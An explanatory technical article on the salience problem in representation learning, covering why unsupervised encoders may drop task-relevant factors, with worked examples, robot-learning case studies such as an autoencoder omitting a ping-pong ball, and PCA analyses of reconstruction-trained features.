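# The salience problem in representation learning: which causal factors a learned representation should keep

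## Why unlabelled data cannot say which factors a task will need

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that turns raw inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the samples of a sound recording, into descriptions that other programs can use more easily. These descriptions are nearly always incomplete. The salience problem is deciding which facts about the input to keep when a description can't hold them all, and it is hardest when nobody has yet specified the task.

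A photograph of a kitchen worktop shows a mug, a breadboard and some crumbs between two lamps of the same make, each either on or off. The file holds a few million pixel values, but a shorter list of causes produced them: the state of each lamp, the position and colour of the mug, the hour of the day, and the place of every crumb. Researchers call such unobserved causes latent factors, or factors of variation. An encoder is a network that maps the image to a vector of numbers, called a representation, code or embedding. A downstream task is any job that uses the representation after training, such as finding the mug for a robot arm or checking whether someone left a lamp on. Factors that do not affect a task's answer are nuisance factors for that task, so the lamps are nuisance factors when finding the mug, and the mug is one when checking the lamps.

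The number of coordinates, the noise in them and any penalty that training places on them all limit how much the vector can carry, and such a limit is commonly called a bottleneck. To find out whether the representation kept a factor, researchers usually freeze the encoder and fit a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts the factor from the representation. Cabannes, Bietti and Balestriero (2022) explain in *On Minimal Variations for Unsupervised Representation Learning* that if a linear function on top of the representation is enough, the search for a solution shrinks from a huge family of functions to a small one, and the downstream task needs far fewer labelled examples. A probe that fails is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, since the factor may still be in the vector in a form that no linear function can recover.

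Training also needs a criterion, a number that the training procedure tries to raise or lower. An autoencoder, for example, is an encoder trained together with a decoder that rebuilds the input from the representation. Its criterion is a reconstruction loss, often the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. The salience of a factor is how much the criterion improves when the representation carries that factor. It depends on the criterion and the data, not on the downstream task. Under a squared pixel loss, a lamp that brightens half the worktop is very salient and a crumb that covers five pixels is hardly salient, even if the downstream task is to count crumbs.

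A different training criterion ranks the factors differently. Much current training without labels rewards an encoder for giving similar representations to two views of one input, where a view is an altered copy or a part of it, such as a recoloured version or a crop. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* that two views share content, style, background and accidental regularities, so agreement alone does not determine which of these the encoder keeps. They analyse a criterion that maximises agreement while forcing the coordinates to be uncorrelated and of equal variance, and they prove that the best encoder with *r* coordinates keeps the *r* patterns that are most stable between views. In their example, an encoder trained on recoloured photographs of faces might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose hair colour. Recolouring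 makes hair colour unstable across views, so the encoder may drop it even if a later task is to sort the photographs by hair colour.

### The textbook's formulation

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Learning*, stated the problem in section 15.3 of their textbook, in the chapter *Representation Learning*. They write $h$ for the full set of latent factors and $x$ for the observation, and assume that the factors produce the observation. The probability of an image is then an average over everything that could have produced it:

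$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_h\, p(x \mid h)$$

In words: take a setting of the factors, find how probable this image is under that setting, and average the result over all settings, each weighted by how often it occurs. Now suppose that the downstream target $y$ is one of the factors, $y = h_i$. A model of $p(x)$ that uncovers the true factors has then already found $y$, and reading it off should be easy. Bayes' rule makes the link visible, because $p(x)$ appears in the expression for the quantity that the task needs:

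$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

How much this helps depends on the shape of $p(x)$, and the textbook describes two extremes. In one, $p(x)$ is uniform. Suppose $x$ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and $y$ records whether $x$ is above some threshold. Samples of $x$ alone give no information about where the threshold is, so unlabelled data don't help with this task, however many samples there are.

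At the other extreme, $x$ comes from a mixture of well-separated clusters, one for each value of $y$. If $y$ has three values, a plot of the unlabelled points shows three humps with empty space between them. A model of $p(x)$ locates the humps without labels, and one labelled example from each is then enough to learn $p(y \mid x)$ perfectly.

Most arguments for learning without labels assume that real data resemble the humps. Cabannes and colleagues list two standard forms of this assumption. The cluster assumption holds that labels stay constant within each connected clump of data, and the weaker low-density assumption holds that the boundaries between classes run through thinly populated regions. One reason to expect this, given in the review *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), is that people may have named the categories they did because the categories were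 already statistically distinct. That is plausible for cats and dogs but much less so for the position of a screw on a workbench. The assumption concerns the task as well as the inputs. *A Modular Theory of Feature Learning* (2016) gives conditions under which features learned without labels provably improve performance on a task. An unlabelled sample helps to check these conditions, but they also require assumptions about structure that the distribution of inputs shares with the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

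The cluster example also has only one factor. The worktop photographs cluster in several ways at once, by the left lamp, by the right lamp, and by day or night, and any of these groupings could be $y$. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the same research problem. Most observations have an extremely large number of causes, the target is one of them, $h_i$, and an unsupervised learner has no information about which $i$ it is.

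### The symmetry argument

One can prove that, without labels, neither cleverer training nor more data will reveal which factors a task will need. Suppose that in one possible future the downstream task concerns the left lamp, and in another it concerns the right lamp. The photographs are the same in both futures, because the choice of task doesn't affect how they are produced. A training procedure without labels is a rule that takes photographs, and perhaps some random numbers, and returns an encoder. Given the same photographs, it returns the same encoder in both futures, or the same distribution of encoders if it uses random numbers.

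Suppose a probe on this encoder recovers the left lamp with accuracy $q_L$ and the right lamp with accuracy $q_R$. If the two futures are equally likely, the expected accuracy is $(q_L + q_R)/2$. If the procedure favours the left lamp and neglects the right, accuracy rises in the first future and falls in the second.

This leaves one hope, which is that $p(x)$ contains a hint. Perhaps the useful factor is the one with the cleaner clusters, and a procedure could look for it. Symmetry removes the hint. Suppose that the collection contains each photograph exactly as often as its mirror image, and let $T$ be the operation of mirroring. $T$ leaves $p(x)$ unchanged and exchanges the lamps, so the state of the right lamp in a photograph equals the state of the left lamp in its mirror image: $R(x) = L(Tx)$. Take any encoder $f$ and build a second one that mirrors the photograph first and then applies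 $f$. Writing $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$ for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another,

$$I\big(f(X);\,L(X)\big) = I\big(f(TX);\,L(TX)\big) = I\big(f(TX);\,R(X)\big).$$

The first equality holds because $X$ and $TX$ have the same distribution, and the second is the definition of $R$. So whatever $f$ keeps of the left lamp, its twin keeps of the right lamp. The two encoders produce codes with the same distribution and the same length. They also have the same squared reconstruction error if the second decoder mirrors its output back, since mirroring only rearranges pixels. An autoencoder whose code can hold only one lamp will therefore encode one of them, or some blend, depending on the random initialisation of its weights.

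A designer can break the tie by hand, for instance with a loss that counts errors in the left half of the picture double. That preference comes from the designer and helps only if the designer guessed the task. Exact symmetry is also rare outside examples like this one. In an ordinary collection of images, one factor will cover more pixels or form cleaner clusters, and the criterion will prefer it. But that preference follows the factor's statistics, so the encoder is the same whichever factor turns out to matter, and the argument from the two futures still applies.

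A related difficulty concerns separating factors more than choosing among them. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) considers two models that explain the same observations equally well, although one model's latent variables are an arbitrary transformation of the other's. Unless some condition rules this out, the recovered variables need not correspond to the true ones, even with infinite data and computation, and the factors a task needs may stay mixed with those it does not. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, planning depends on the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, but not on the colour of the cars or the billboards along the road. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes that separating the true factors is impossible without extra assumptions or supervision.

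### A hundred switches and a ten-bit code

Suppose we replace the worktop with a panel of 100 switches, each set independently by a fair coin. The input $x$ is the list of bits $b_1, \dots, b_{100}$, and the encoder must reduce it to a 10-bit code $z$ before anyone asks about a particular switch. Reordering the switches leaves $p(x)$ unchanged, so the data give no reason to prefer one set of ten switches to another.

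The information that the code carries about single switches obeys

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} I(b_i; z) \;\le\; I(b_1,\dots,b_{100};\, z) \;\le\; H(z) \;\le\; 10,$$

where $H(z)$ is the entropy of the code, its average information content. The last two steps hold because a code cannot reveal more than it contains and 10 binary digits contain at most 10 bits. The first step uses the independence of the switches, and it can be a strict inequality. A code that stores only whether switches 1 and 2 agree reveals one bit about the pair and nothing about either switch alone. On average, then, the code holds at most a tenth of a bit about each switch.

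The obvious code copies ten of the switches. Answers about those ten are always right, while answers about the other ninety are guesses that are right half the time. For a switch picked at random, the accuracy is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, or 55%.

A code of the same size can exceed 55% average accuracy, because the bound above limits information and not accuracy. One such code divides the panel into ten groups of ten and stores, for each group, whether most of its switches are up, settling five-five ties with a coin flip. The stored vote agrees with any given switch in its group about 62% of the time, so this code is more accurate on average than copying ten switches. Yet summed over individual switches, it carries only about 4.4 bits of information, while the copying code carries the full 10. Which code is better depends on whether a slightly informed guess about every switch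 is more useful than certainty about a tenth of them and no information about the rest.

*Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (Hu, Jayant et al., 2026) contains a proof that implies a ceiling on accuracy in this setting, where an encoder fixes its code before a decoder learns which question to answer. Suppose the decoder predicts each switch with error rate $\varepsilon$. Given the code, the only uncertainty left about a switch is whether the prediction was wrong. That uncertainty is at most $h_2(\varepsilon)$ bits, where $h_2(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$. The code must supply the rest, so its length is at least $100\,(1 - h_2(\varepsilon))$ bits. For a 10-bit code, $h_2(\varepsilon)$ must be at least 0.9 and the error rate at least 31.6%, so the code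 can answer at most about 68.4% of random questions correctly. The same limit applies to the average error rate when rates differ between switches. Cutting the error to 5% takes at least 72 bits, and cutting it to 1% takes at least 92, nearly one per switch.

Independent fair bits are a hard case, and Hu and colleagues also describe a much easier one. If at most $k$ out of $W$ features can be active in any one input, the code length that they prove sufficient grows with $k$ and with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, but does not depend on $W$. The saving can be very large. For example, an exact list of ten objects from a catalogue of a million takes only 178 bits. But the saving depends on a firm limit on how many features are active together, and being rare and independent of each other does not give features such a limit. Listing the objects in a scene also takes fewer bits than describing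 each object's position, orientation, colour and shadow.

### Keeping everything

If the encoder cannot identify the right factor, it might keep all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues call this the brute force solution. The encoder learns a representation that captures every reasonably salient factor and disentangles them, so that each has its own coordinate or direction. A small amount of labelled data would then be enough to find the relevant direction, whichever factor $h_i$ the task needs.

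Four years earlier, two of the three textbook authors had recommended something close to it. Bengio and colleagues distinguished invariant features, which drop the variations that a task does not need, from disentangled ones, which keep those variations but separate them from the rest. Invariance requires deciding what is irrelevant. They argued that this is often hard to do in advance, and that a single set of features may end up serving several tasks that need different subsets. They concluded that the most robust approach is to disentangle as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, repeated the advice and added that success would be almost like solving in advance every task relevant to the data.

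Even the advice to discard "as little as is practical" requires discarding something when there is a bottleneck. The review proposes to drop first the local directions of variation that are least represented in the training data, much as principal component analysis drops the directions of smallest variance. This rule defines salience in a way that is biased against small and rare things. The textbook gives an example of how a similar rule can fail, in which a robot's autoencoder left out a ping-pong ball.

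In 2016 the textbook called brute force infeasible because no representation can capture all or most of the factors that influence an observation. It asks, for example, whether the representation of a visual scene should always encode the smallest objects in the background. It compares this with change blindness, in which people fail to notice changes in their surroundings that are irrelevant to what they are doing, and cites a 1998 study by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin. The comparison makes it easier to accept that a good visual system leaves things out, but it is less helpful for designing an encoder, because an encoder trained without labels lacks the task that usually determines what a person ignores.

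How much is lost by keeping a little of everything depends on how many bits the representation can hold. *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint* (Stiles and Wornell, 2026) analyses this in a mathematical model with Gaussian inputs and tasks, where the encoder keeps a limited number of bits about each input and does not observe which task will follow. A generalist encoder spreads its bits evenly over all the directions in which inputs vary, while a specialist uses them on only a few. If those few matter more to the later tasks than the average direction does, the specialist does better when bits are scarce, because each bit reduces the error on those tasks more. When bits are plentiful it does worse, because the directions it ignored leave an error that its additional bits cannot remove.

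Even a complete list of the tasks may not yield one correct ranking of factors, because the best ranking can depend on how many bits the representation has. Stiles and Wornell construct a pair of tasks, one that comes up 255 times in 256 and needs moderate precision, and one that comes up once in 256 and supports far finer prediction. With 8 bits, the best encoder gives all of them to the common task. With 32 bits, it gives the rare task the larger share, and the order flips at around 24. Any single Gaussian training target fixes the order, so at one of those two budgets its loss is more than 5.67 times the minimum achievable. The gap depends on tasks of very high and very unequal precision. When every task is noisy, with a signal-to-noise ratio no higher than 2, one fixed target built from the average of the tasks stays within 16% of the optimum at every budget, though building that target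 still requires knowing the tasks.

### Three responses

The problem looked less pressing in 2016 than it does now. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that unsupervised pretraining had been "largely abandoned" outside language processing, because supervised training did better wherever labels were plentiful. Labels also directly specify which factor matters. Ten years later, Luthra and colleagues describe training without labels as performing well across vision, language and speech. Many more encoders now have their representations fixed before anyone has chosen a task, as in section 15.3.

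The textbook describes three ways to respond. The first is to train with a supervised signal alongside the unsupervised one, so that the model captures the factors that the labels depend on. The second, for purely unsupervised training, is to make the representation much larger. The third, which the textbook called an emerging strategy, is to change the criterion that defines which causes are salient. For example, a model trained with squared error left the ears off generated images of heads, and a loss learned by a second network restored them.

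Labels for the left lamp break the tie between the two lamps with real information about the task, though an encoder that follows them closely may represent the right lamp less accurately than before. A larger representation can keep both lamps, which makes the tie harmless as long as all the factors that might matter still fit. A new criterion breaks the tie by assuming which factors matter. If it favours recognisable shapes, it helps every task that depends on them, but the next task may not be one of those.

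Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that later research would find better ways of determining which factors to represent, and would develop mechanisms for representing different factors depending on the task. The symmetry argument assumes that the encoder processes the image before the question is known, whereas such a mechanism would give the encoder both together. For the panel of a hundred switches, an encoder that gets the question first needs one bit to answer it without error, instead of a hundred.

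## The ping-pong ball that a robot's autoencoder left out

In their chapter *Representation Learning*, Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate the salience problem with two pictures from a robotics task. One is a camera image of a scene with a ping-pong ball, and the other is an autoencoder's reconstruction of that image, with the ball missing. The task depended on the ball, so its presence and coordinates were factors the representation should have kept. The same robot could handle larger objects, such as baseballs.

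Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robot learning at Berkeley, supplied the pictures. The published account consists of the figure, its caption and a sentence about the baseballs. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the failure to the autoencoder's "limited capacity" and to training with mean squared error, which did not make the ball salient enough to encode. They do not say how long the code was, how many images the autoencoder trained on, what the robot had to do with the ball or how often it failed. They also do not report probing the code for the ball's position, so the code may have contained it even though the decoder didn't draw the ball. Their explanation is still plausible, because a simple calculation with squared error gives the same result.

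### The cost of leaving out a small ball

Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Suppose that the decoder draws an empty table and omits a ball that covers 5 by 5 pixels and differs from the table by 0.5 in brightness. Each of those 25 pixels is wrong by 0.5, so the summed squared error is 25 × 0.5² = 6.25. The same sum gives the cost of other omissions:

| What the reconstruction omits | Pixels affected | Error in each | Summed squared error |
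|---|---|---|---|
| A ball of 5 by 5 pixels | 25 | 0.5 | 6.25 |
| A change in the lighting | 10,000 | 0.05 | 25 |
| A ball of 15 by 15 pixels | 225 | 0.5 | 56.25 |

A lighting change of a twentieth of the brightness range is easy to overlook, but omitting it costs four times as much as omitting the small ball. If the code has room for only one of the two, training will favour the lighting. Even a pure white ball on a pure black table would only tie with it, at 25. The large ball costs more than twice as much as the lighting, so a tight bottleneck drops the small ball first and the large one last. (A real baseball is a little under twice as wide as a ping-pong ball, so at the same distance and contrast its omission would cost about three and a half times as much, not nine times.)

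The decoder also has to place the small ball more precisely than the large one. If it draws the ball *k* pixels too far to one side, pixels are wrong both where the ball should be and where it was drawn. For shifts up to the ball's width, the total squared error is 2 × 5*k* × 0.5² = 2.5*k*. At 2.5 pixels this reaches 6.25, the same as drawing no ball, and beyond that an empty table gives a lower error. For the large ball the break-even point is 7.5 pixels. So storing only a rough position for the small ball does little to reduce the error, although the decoder can reduce it somewhat by drawing a faint smudge.

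*ILeSiA* (2024) describes a similar failure in a robot system whose code length is known. The system watches a robot through a camera and scores the risk that something has gone wrong. In one trial of picking up a peg, the autoencoder's reconstruction left out the peg and the system raised a false alarm. Codes of 12 numbers were enough to reconstruct fault events but often blurred details such as the peg's rotation. Codes of 48 or 64 numbers captured more of the rotations, but not all of them. Even with these longer codes, the loss put no particular emphasis on the peg.

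Much larger models may have the same weakness. In a test on *IntPhys 2* (2025), a benchmark of intuitive physics, a ball disappeared from the video model Cosmos's reconstruction after a few frames while it was still visible in the original. The paper suggests the ball's small size as the cause but calls this speculative. The drastic cut in frame rate needed to fit the model's input may also have contributed.

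### Storing positions instead of pixel values

Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015) described an autoencoder designed for robot control in *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*. They tested it on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, using one arm and an ordinary colour camera. The robot first learned a "blind" controller that used only the positions of its joints and gripper. This controller rarely completed a task, but its attempts produced about 5,000 images per task in which the relevant objects moved. They trained the autoencoder on those images, and the robot then learned a new controller that used both the autoencoder's code and its joint positions.

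The encoder starts with three convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across the image. The last layer produces 16 response maps, each with high values wherever one learned pattern appears. A conventional encoder would compress the values in these maps. Finn and colleagues instead reduce each map to one position, with an operation called a spatial soft arg-max. Let $a_{cij}$ be the response of map $c$ at pixel $(i,j)$. A softmax turns the responses into probabilities that sum to one over the map:

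$$s_{cij} = \frac{e^{a_{cij}/\alpha}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{a_{ci'j'}/\alpha}}$$

Training also sets $\alpha$, which controls how strongly the highest response dominates. The encoder then computes the average position under these probabilities:

$$f_c = \Big(\sum_{i,j} i\, s_{cij},\; \sum_{i,j} j\, s_{cij}\Big)$$

For a single row of four pixels with responses 0, 0, 5 and 0, and $\alpha = 1$, the third pixel gets 98% of the probability and the average position is 2.99. This average is close to the peak's position and changes smoothly with the responses, so the network can learn by gradient descent. The 16 maps yield 16 "feature points", or 32 numbers, and a single linear layer is trained to reconstruct a small greyscale copy of the image from them.

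Once a filter responds to an object, the code represents the object's position with two numbers, whether the object covers 25 pixels or 2,500. The code is also convenient for control, because a robot needs a block's coordinates to move it. But each map always produces one point, which is an average position. If two identical balls are on the table, the point can fall in the empty space between them. If the ball is hidden, the map still produces a point.

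Finn and colleagues also added a smoothness penalty to the reconstruction loss:

$$g_{\text{slow}}(f_t) = \lVert (f_{t+1} - f_t) - (f_t - f_{t-1}) \rVert^2$$

The penalty is the squared change in a point's velocity. A coordinate that goes from 10 to 12 to 14 has a penalty of 0, while one that goes from 10 to 12 and back to 10 has a penalty of 16. This discourages points from jumping between unrelated parts of the image, since real objects rarely move like that.

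### What the goal image selected

The decoder had to minimise squared pixel error, and a lighting change can add to that error across many pixels at once. Finn and colleagues found that the autoencoder devoted some of its feature points to sudden changes in lighting and camera exposure. This improved the reconstruction but produced noisy points that made it hard to train a controller.

To remove them, the researchers placed the objects in their goal positions and recorded fifty images over two seconds. A feature point counted as present in an image if at least 95% of its map's probability lay within a 3-by-3 window around it. They dropped every point that was not present in all fifty images and used the average positions of the remaining points as the controller's target. On a task of scooping up a bag of rice, this kept three of the 16 points. In a separate ranking of how well each point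 helped to predict the scene, those three came first, second and fourth.

The main comparison was a task in which the robot had to push a Lego block 30 cm across a table. Finn and colleagues ran each controller ten times and measured how far from the goal the block ended up:

| State given to the controller | Reconstruction loss | Mean distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| Older autoencoder, code of 10 numbers | 7.23 | 8.4 cm |
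| Conventional convolutional autoencoder, 32 numbers | 5.29 | 24.3 cm (unstable) |
| Spatial autoencoder without smoothness penalty | 6.07 | 5.1 cm |
| Spatial autoencoder without pruning | 6.01 | 30.0 cm (unstable) |
| Complete spatial autoencoder | 6.01 | 0.9 cm |
| No vision | none | 4.6 cm |

The conventional convolutional autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction loss, but it never gave a stable controller and did worse than having no camera. Reconstruction loss therefore did not reliably predict whether a code would be useful to the robot.

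Without pruning, the spatial autoencoder also failed, at the same reconstruction loss of 6.01, so the soft arg-max alone does not explain the difference. Pruning some of its points reduced the distance from 30 cm to 0.9 cm. The conventional autoencoder had no comparable filter, since its 32 numbers are not positions and have no presence score. Some of its failure may therefore have come from clutter in the code rather than missing information. The learning algorithm also matters because it fitted simple linear models of how the state changes, using five trials at a time, and erratic inputs easily distort such a fit.

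On the other three tasks, the researchers compared the complete method only with the blind controller. With the complete method, the robot dropped a bag from a spoon into a bowl in 10 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for the blind controller. It scooped the rice into a bowl in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with none, and hung a loop of rope on a hook in 60 of 70, compared with 7.

These results depended on information about the task that the images alone did not contain. The architecture was designed on the assumption that positions matter. The blind controller moved towards a gripper position that people had specified, so the things that moved in the training images were often involved in the task. The goal image then determined which points the final controller would use. In the textbook's terms, this information is a supervised signal, although it took very little effort to provide,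 and most of it arrived after the autoencoder had finished training.

Because of that timing, a goal image can be used to discard a point that follows the lighting, but not to add one for an object that the encoder never tracked. None of the four tasks used a ping-pong ball, so the experiments do not show whether the spatial autoencoder would have kept it.

### Small objects in robot learning since 2025

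Researchers who still train with pixel reconstruction have several ways to make small objects count for more, the most direct being to change the weights in the sum. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) gives a high weight to pixels that affect the robot's controller and a low weight to the background. With a weight of 10 on the small ball's pixels and 1 elsewhere, omitting the ball in the earlier example would add 62.5 to the error, while omitting the lighting change would add about 26. But the weights come from a controller, so the method needs one that already responds to the ball.

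In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) train a mask that hides parts of the image, and the decoder reconstructs only what remains. To stop the mask from hiding everything, they also train the encoder to predict the robot's last action from the change between two frames. This rewards the encoder for keeping whatever moves with the robot, but may reward it much less for keeping a ball that the robot has not yet touched.

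People can also point out the important objects. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) applies this to world models, which are networks that learn to predict what happens next so that an agent can practise inside the prediction. In the video game *Hollow Knight*, a standard world model reconstructed the scenery accurately but lost the player and the boss. The researchers marked the important objects in a few frames, typically 6 to 12, and a pretrained segmentation network then tracked them and supplied a separate vector for each. In 13 Atari games where the segmentation network could find all the relevant objects, the average score rose from 148% to 186% of the human level. In 13 others where it could not find them all, the average rose from 81% to 83%.

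Many robot systems now skip reconstruction and learn from demonstrations in which a person steers the robot. The training loss measures errors in the predicted actions, which makes a small object salient whenever the right action depends on it. But the network can still lose the object when it downsamples the image. ResNet-18, a standard image network, reduces a 76×76-pixel image to a 3×3 grid by its last stage, so a small block shares its cell with a large part of the scene.

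*Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reads from an earlier stage with a finer grid and weights the grid's cells according to the gripper's position and opening. On a real robot that had to build a giraffe from three small blocks, the method succeeded in 65% or 70% of 20 attempts, depending on the stage it read from, compared with 35% for the spatial softmax from the 2015 paper. A method that zoomed in on a predicted region succeeded in only 20%, partly because it sometimes zoomed in on the wrong place. *PALM* (2026) avoids that prediction by cropping around the gripper, whose position the robot already knows.

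Better camera views are the other common remedy. Nearly all current two-armed systems have cameras on their wrists, so a small object appears large in the image just as the gripper reaches it. In *EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026), training policies without wrist cameras reduced average success on seven real tasks from 52% to 27%. *Fisheye-VLA* (2026) replaces the front and wrist cameras with a single wide-angle one and renders an overview and two close-ups from its image, without increasing the amount of visual input.

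Hari and colleagues also use one fixed stereo camera, but their system selects a gaze point and crops the image around it at several scales, so that the object there gets the most detail. On a task that included putting the cap on a marker, the gaze system succeeded in 17 of 25 trials, while a policy with the same camera and no gaze succeeded in 1. Without the multi-scale crops, the gaze system's successes on the marker task fell to 5, and its average success rate over all seven tasks fell from 66.5% to 46.5%.

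The researchers give the gaze system a list of relevant objects for each task. A small network learns by trial and error which object to look at, and it is rewarded when its gaze makes the demonstrated actions easier to predict. Someone would have to put a ping-pong ball on the list before the network could learn to look at it. The system also aims at whole objects and cannot yet learn to look at a particular part of one.

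## Object classes in the low-variance part of images

A ping-pong ball covers so few pixels that reconstructing it reduces an autoencoder's error only slightly. Similarly, a fox may fill half a photograph, but the details that distinguish it from a dog change the pixels much less than the lighting or background colour does. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured this effect on standard image collections. They separated the directions in which images vary a lot from those in which they vary little, and found that classifiers usually did better with the low-variance part.

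### Principal component analysis

An image with $D$ pixel values is a point in a $D$-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a pattern of changes across the image, such as all pixels brightening together. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average image from each image and finds the direction along which the images have the largest variance. It then finds the direction of largest variance at right angles to all the previous ones, and repeats this step until it has $D$ directions, called the principal components. These are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and the variances along them, $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots \ge v_D$, are its eigenvalues.

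A code of $K$ numbers can record where an image lies along the first $K$ components. The mean squared error of the reconstruction is then the variance along all the others:

$$\text{error}(K) = v_{K+1} + v_{K+2} + \dots + v_D$$

No linear autoencoder, one whose encoder and decoder only multiply by matrices, can reconstruct the images better than PCA with the same code size $K$. Its reconstructions all lie in a $K$-dimensional subspace, and *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) uses the Eckart–Young theorem to prove that the best such subspace is spanned by the top $K$ principal components. In *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025) credit Baldi and Hornik with the equivalence between linear autoencoders and PCA. The paper adds that training recovers the subspace but not the individual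 components, because the decoder can undo any invertible mixing of the code.

### A class with variance 1 and a nuisance with variance 9

Suppose each input has two uncorrelated coordinates, a nuisance $n$ with variance 9 and a class $c$. The class is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1. If the code has one dimension, storing $n$ leaves a reconstruction error of 1 and storing $c$ leaves an error of 9. Training on reconstruction alone therefore keeps the nuisance, and a classifier trained on the code does no better than chance.

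Labels can change this. Balestriero and LeCun analyse a loss that adds a supervised error to $\lambda$ times the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert W^\top V^\top X - Y \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\, \lVert Z^\top V^\top X - X \rVert_F^2$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs and $Y$ the labels, $V$ is the encoder, $W$ is a linear classifier, $Z$ is the decoder, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The classifier and the decoder take the same code, $V^\top X$, as input. With $\lambda = 0$ the problem is ordinary least-squares regression, and as $\lambda$ grows the solution approaches PCA.

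In the example the label is $c$ itself, and the average losses per input are:

| The code stores | Supervised error | Reconstruction error | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nuisance | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| The class | 0 | 9 | 9λ |

The class wins when $9\lambda < 1 + \lambda$, which means $\lambda < 1/8$.

The code could also blend the two coordinates. Any blend can be scaled to $z = a\,(n/3) + b\,c$ with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, so that $z$ has variance 1. The best linear prediction from $z$ then removes $b^2$ of the supervised error and $9a^2 + b^2$ of the reconstruction error. Together these reduce the combined loss by

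$$b^2 + \lambda(9a^2 + b^2) = 9\lambda\, a^2 + (1+\lambda)\, b^2.$$

This is a weighted average of $9\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$, so a blend never beats the better of the two pure codes. The optimal encoder therefore switches abruptly from the class to the nuisance as $\lambda$ rises past $1/8$. A stronger nuisance lowers this threshold, to $1/99$ when its variance is 100.

Esser and colleagues give a version in which the class coordinate is noisy. The two classes are centred at −1 and +1, with variance 1 around each centre, which gives the class coordinate a total variance of 2. The nuisance has variance 3, so a one-dimensional autoencoder still keeps the nuisance.

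A two-dimensional code removes the conflict because it can hold both coordinates. The severity of the problem for real images therefore depends on how large a code must be to include the information required for classification.

### Classifying filtered photographs

TinyImageNet is a collection of small colour photographs, 64 by 64 pixels, in 200 classes. Balestriero and LeCun projected its images onto some of their principal components and discarded the rest. They then trained ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on the filtered images and tested it on images filtered in the same way. With the top components, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, it reached 45% accuracy. With the bottom components, which explain only 20%, it reached 55%. (The two sets overlap, which is why the shares add up to more than 100%.)

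The filtered images suggest why. Images made from the top components look blurred because they keep broad areas of light and colour, while those made from the bottom components keep outlines. *From Pixels to Components* (Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues, 2025) shows the same division, with colours in the top components and edges in the bottom ones.

The word "uninformative" in the paper's title is too strong for this result. Guessing among 200 classes would be right 0.5% of the time, so the top components still contain a lot of information about the class. The bottom set also has many more directions than the top one, because variance in natural images falls roughly exponentially from one component to the next and a small share of the components explains most of it. The experiment therefore shows that much of the information about classes is spread over directions that a small code chosen by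 variance would leave out, but it doesn't show that any single low-variance direction is more useful than a high-variance one.

To estimate how large a code would have to be, Balestriero and LeCun define an alignment measure:

$$\text{alignment}(k) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top Y\, P_{1:k} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y^\top Y\, P \rVert_F^2}$$

Each column of $P$ lists one component's values over all the training images, scaled to unit length, and $P_{1:k}$ contains the first $k$ columns. The measure compares the variation in the labels that the first $k$ components can explain to the variation that all the components can explain. In the example with variances 9 and 1, alignment is 0 for $k=1$ and 1 for $k=2$.

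Across seven data sets, high alignment was easiest to reach on images without backgrounds, where a code with about 20% as many dimensions as the image was enough. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar small photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes, and alignment was lower with 100 classes, especially for small codes. On TinyImageNet, alignment grew only linearly with code size, so full alignment needed a code as large as the image, which means the autoencoder no longer compressed it.

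The measure uses a linear classifier on the raw pixels as its standard, which is a weakness because such classifiers recognise objects in photographs poorly. A code can therefore have an alignment of 1 and still be of little use. The ResNet-9 experiment avoids this problem because the network is nonlinear.

### High-variance directions first

Even an autoencoder with enough capacity to keep every component learns high-variance components much faster than low-variance ones. Suppose gradient descent trains a single linear layer to copy its input. At each step, the fraction of a coordinate that the layer fails to reproduce is multiplied by $1 - \eta v$, where $v$ is the coordinate's variance and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.01$, this factor is 0.91 for the nuisance with variance 9 and 0.99 for the class with variance 1. The layer reproduces 90% of the nuisance after 25 steps but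 needs 230 steps to reproduce 90% of the class. The variances of real image components differ by much more than a factor of nine.

Balestriero and LeCun observed this order in deep convolutional and fully connected autoencoders by tracking the reconstruction error along each principal component during training. If the encoder is sufficiently powerful, their linear analysis holds at the start of training with any decoder, and throughout training with a linear one. Their experiments extend the finding to later stages of training with nonlinear decoders. Reconstructions can look good long before the code is useful for recognition.

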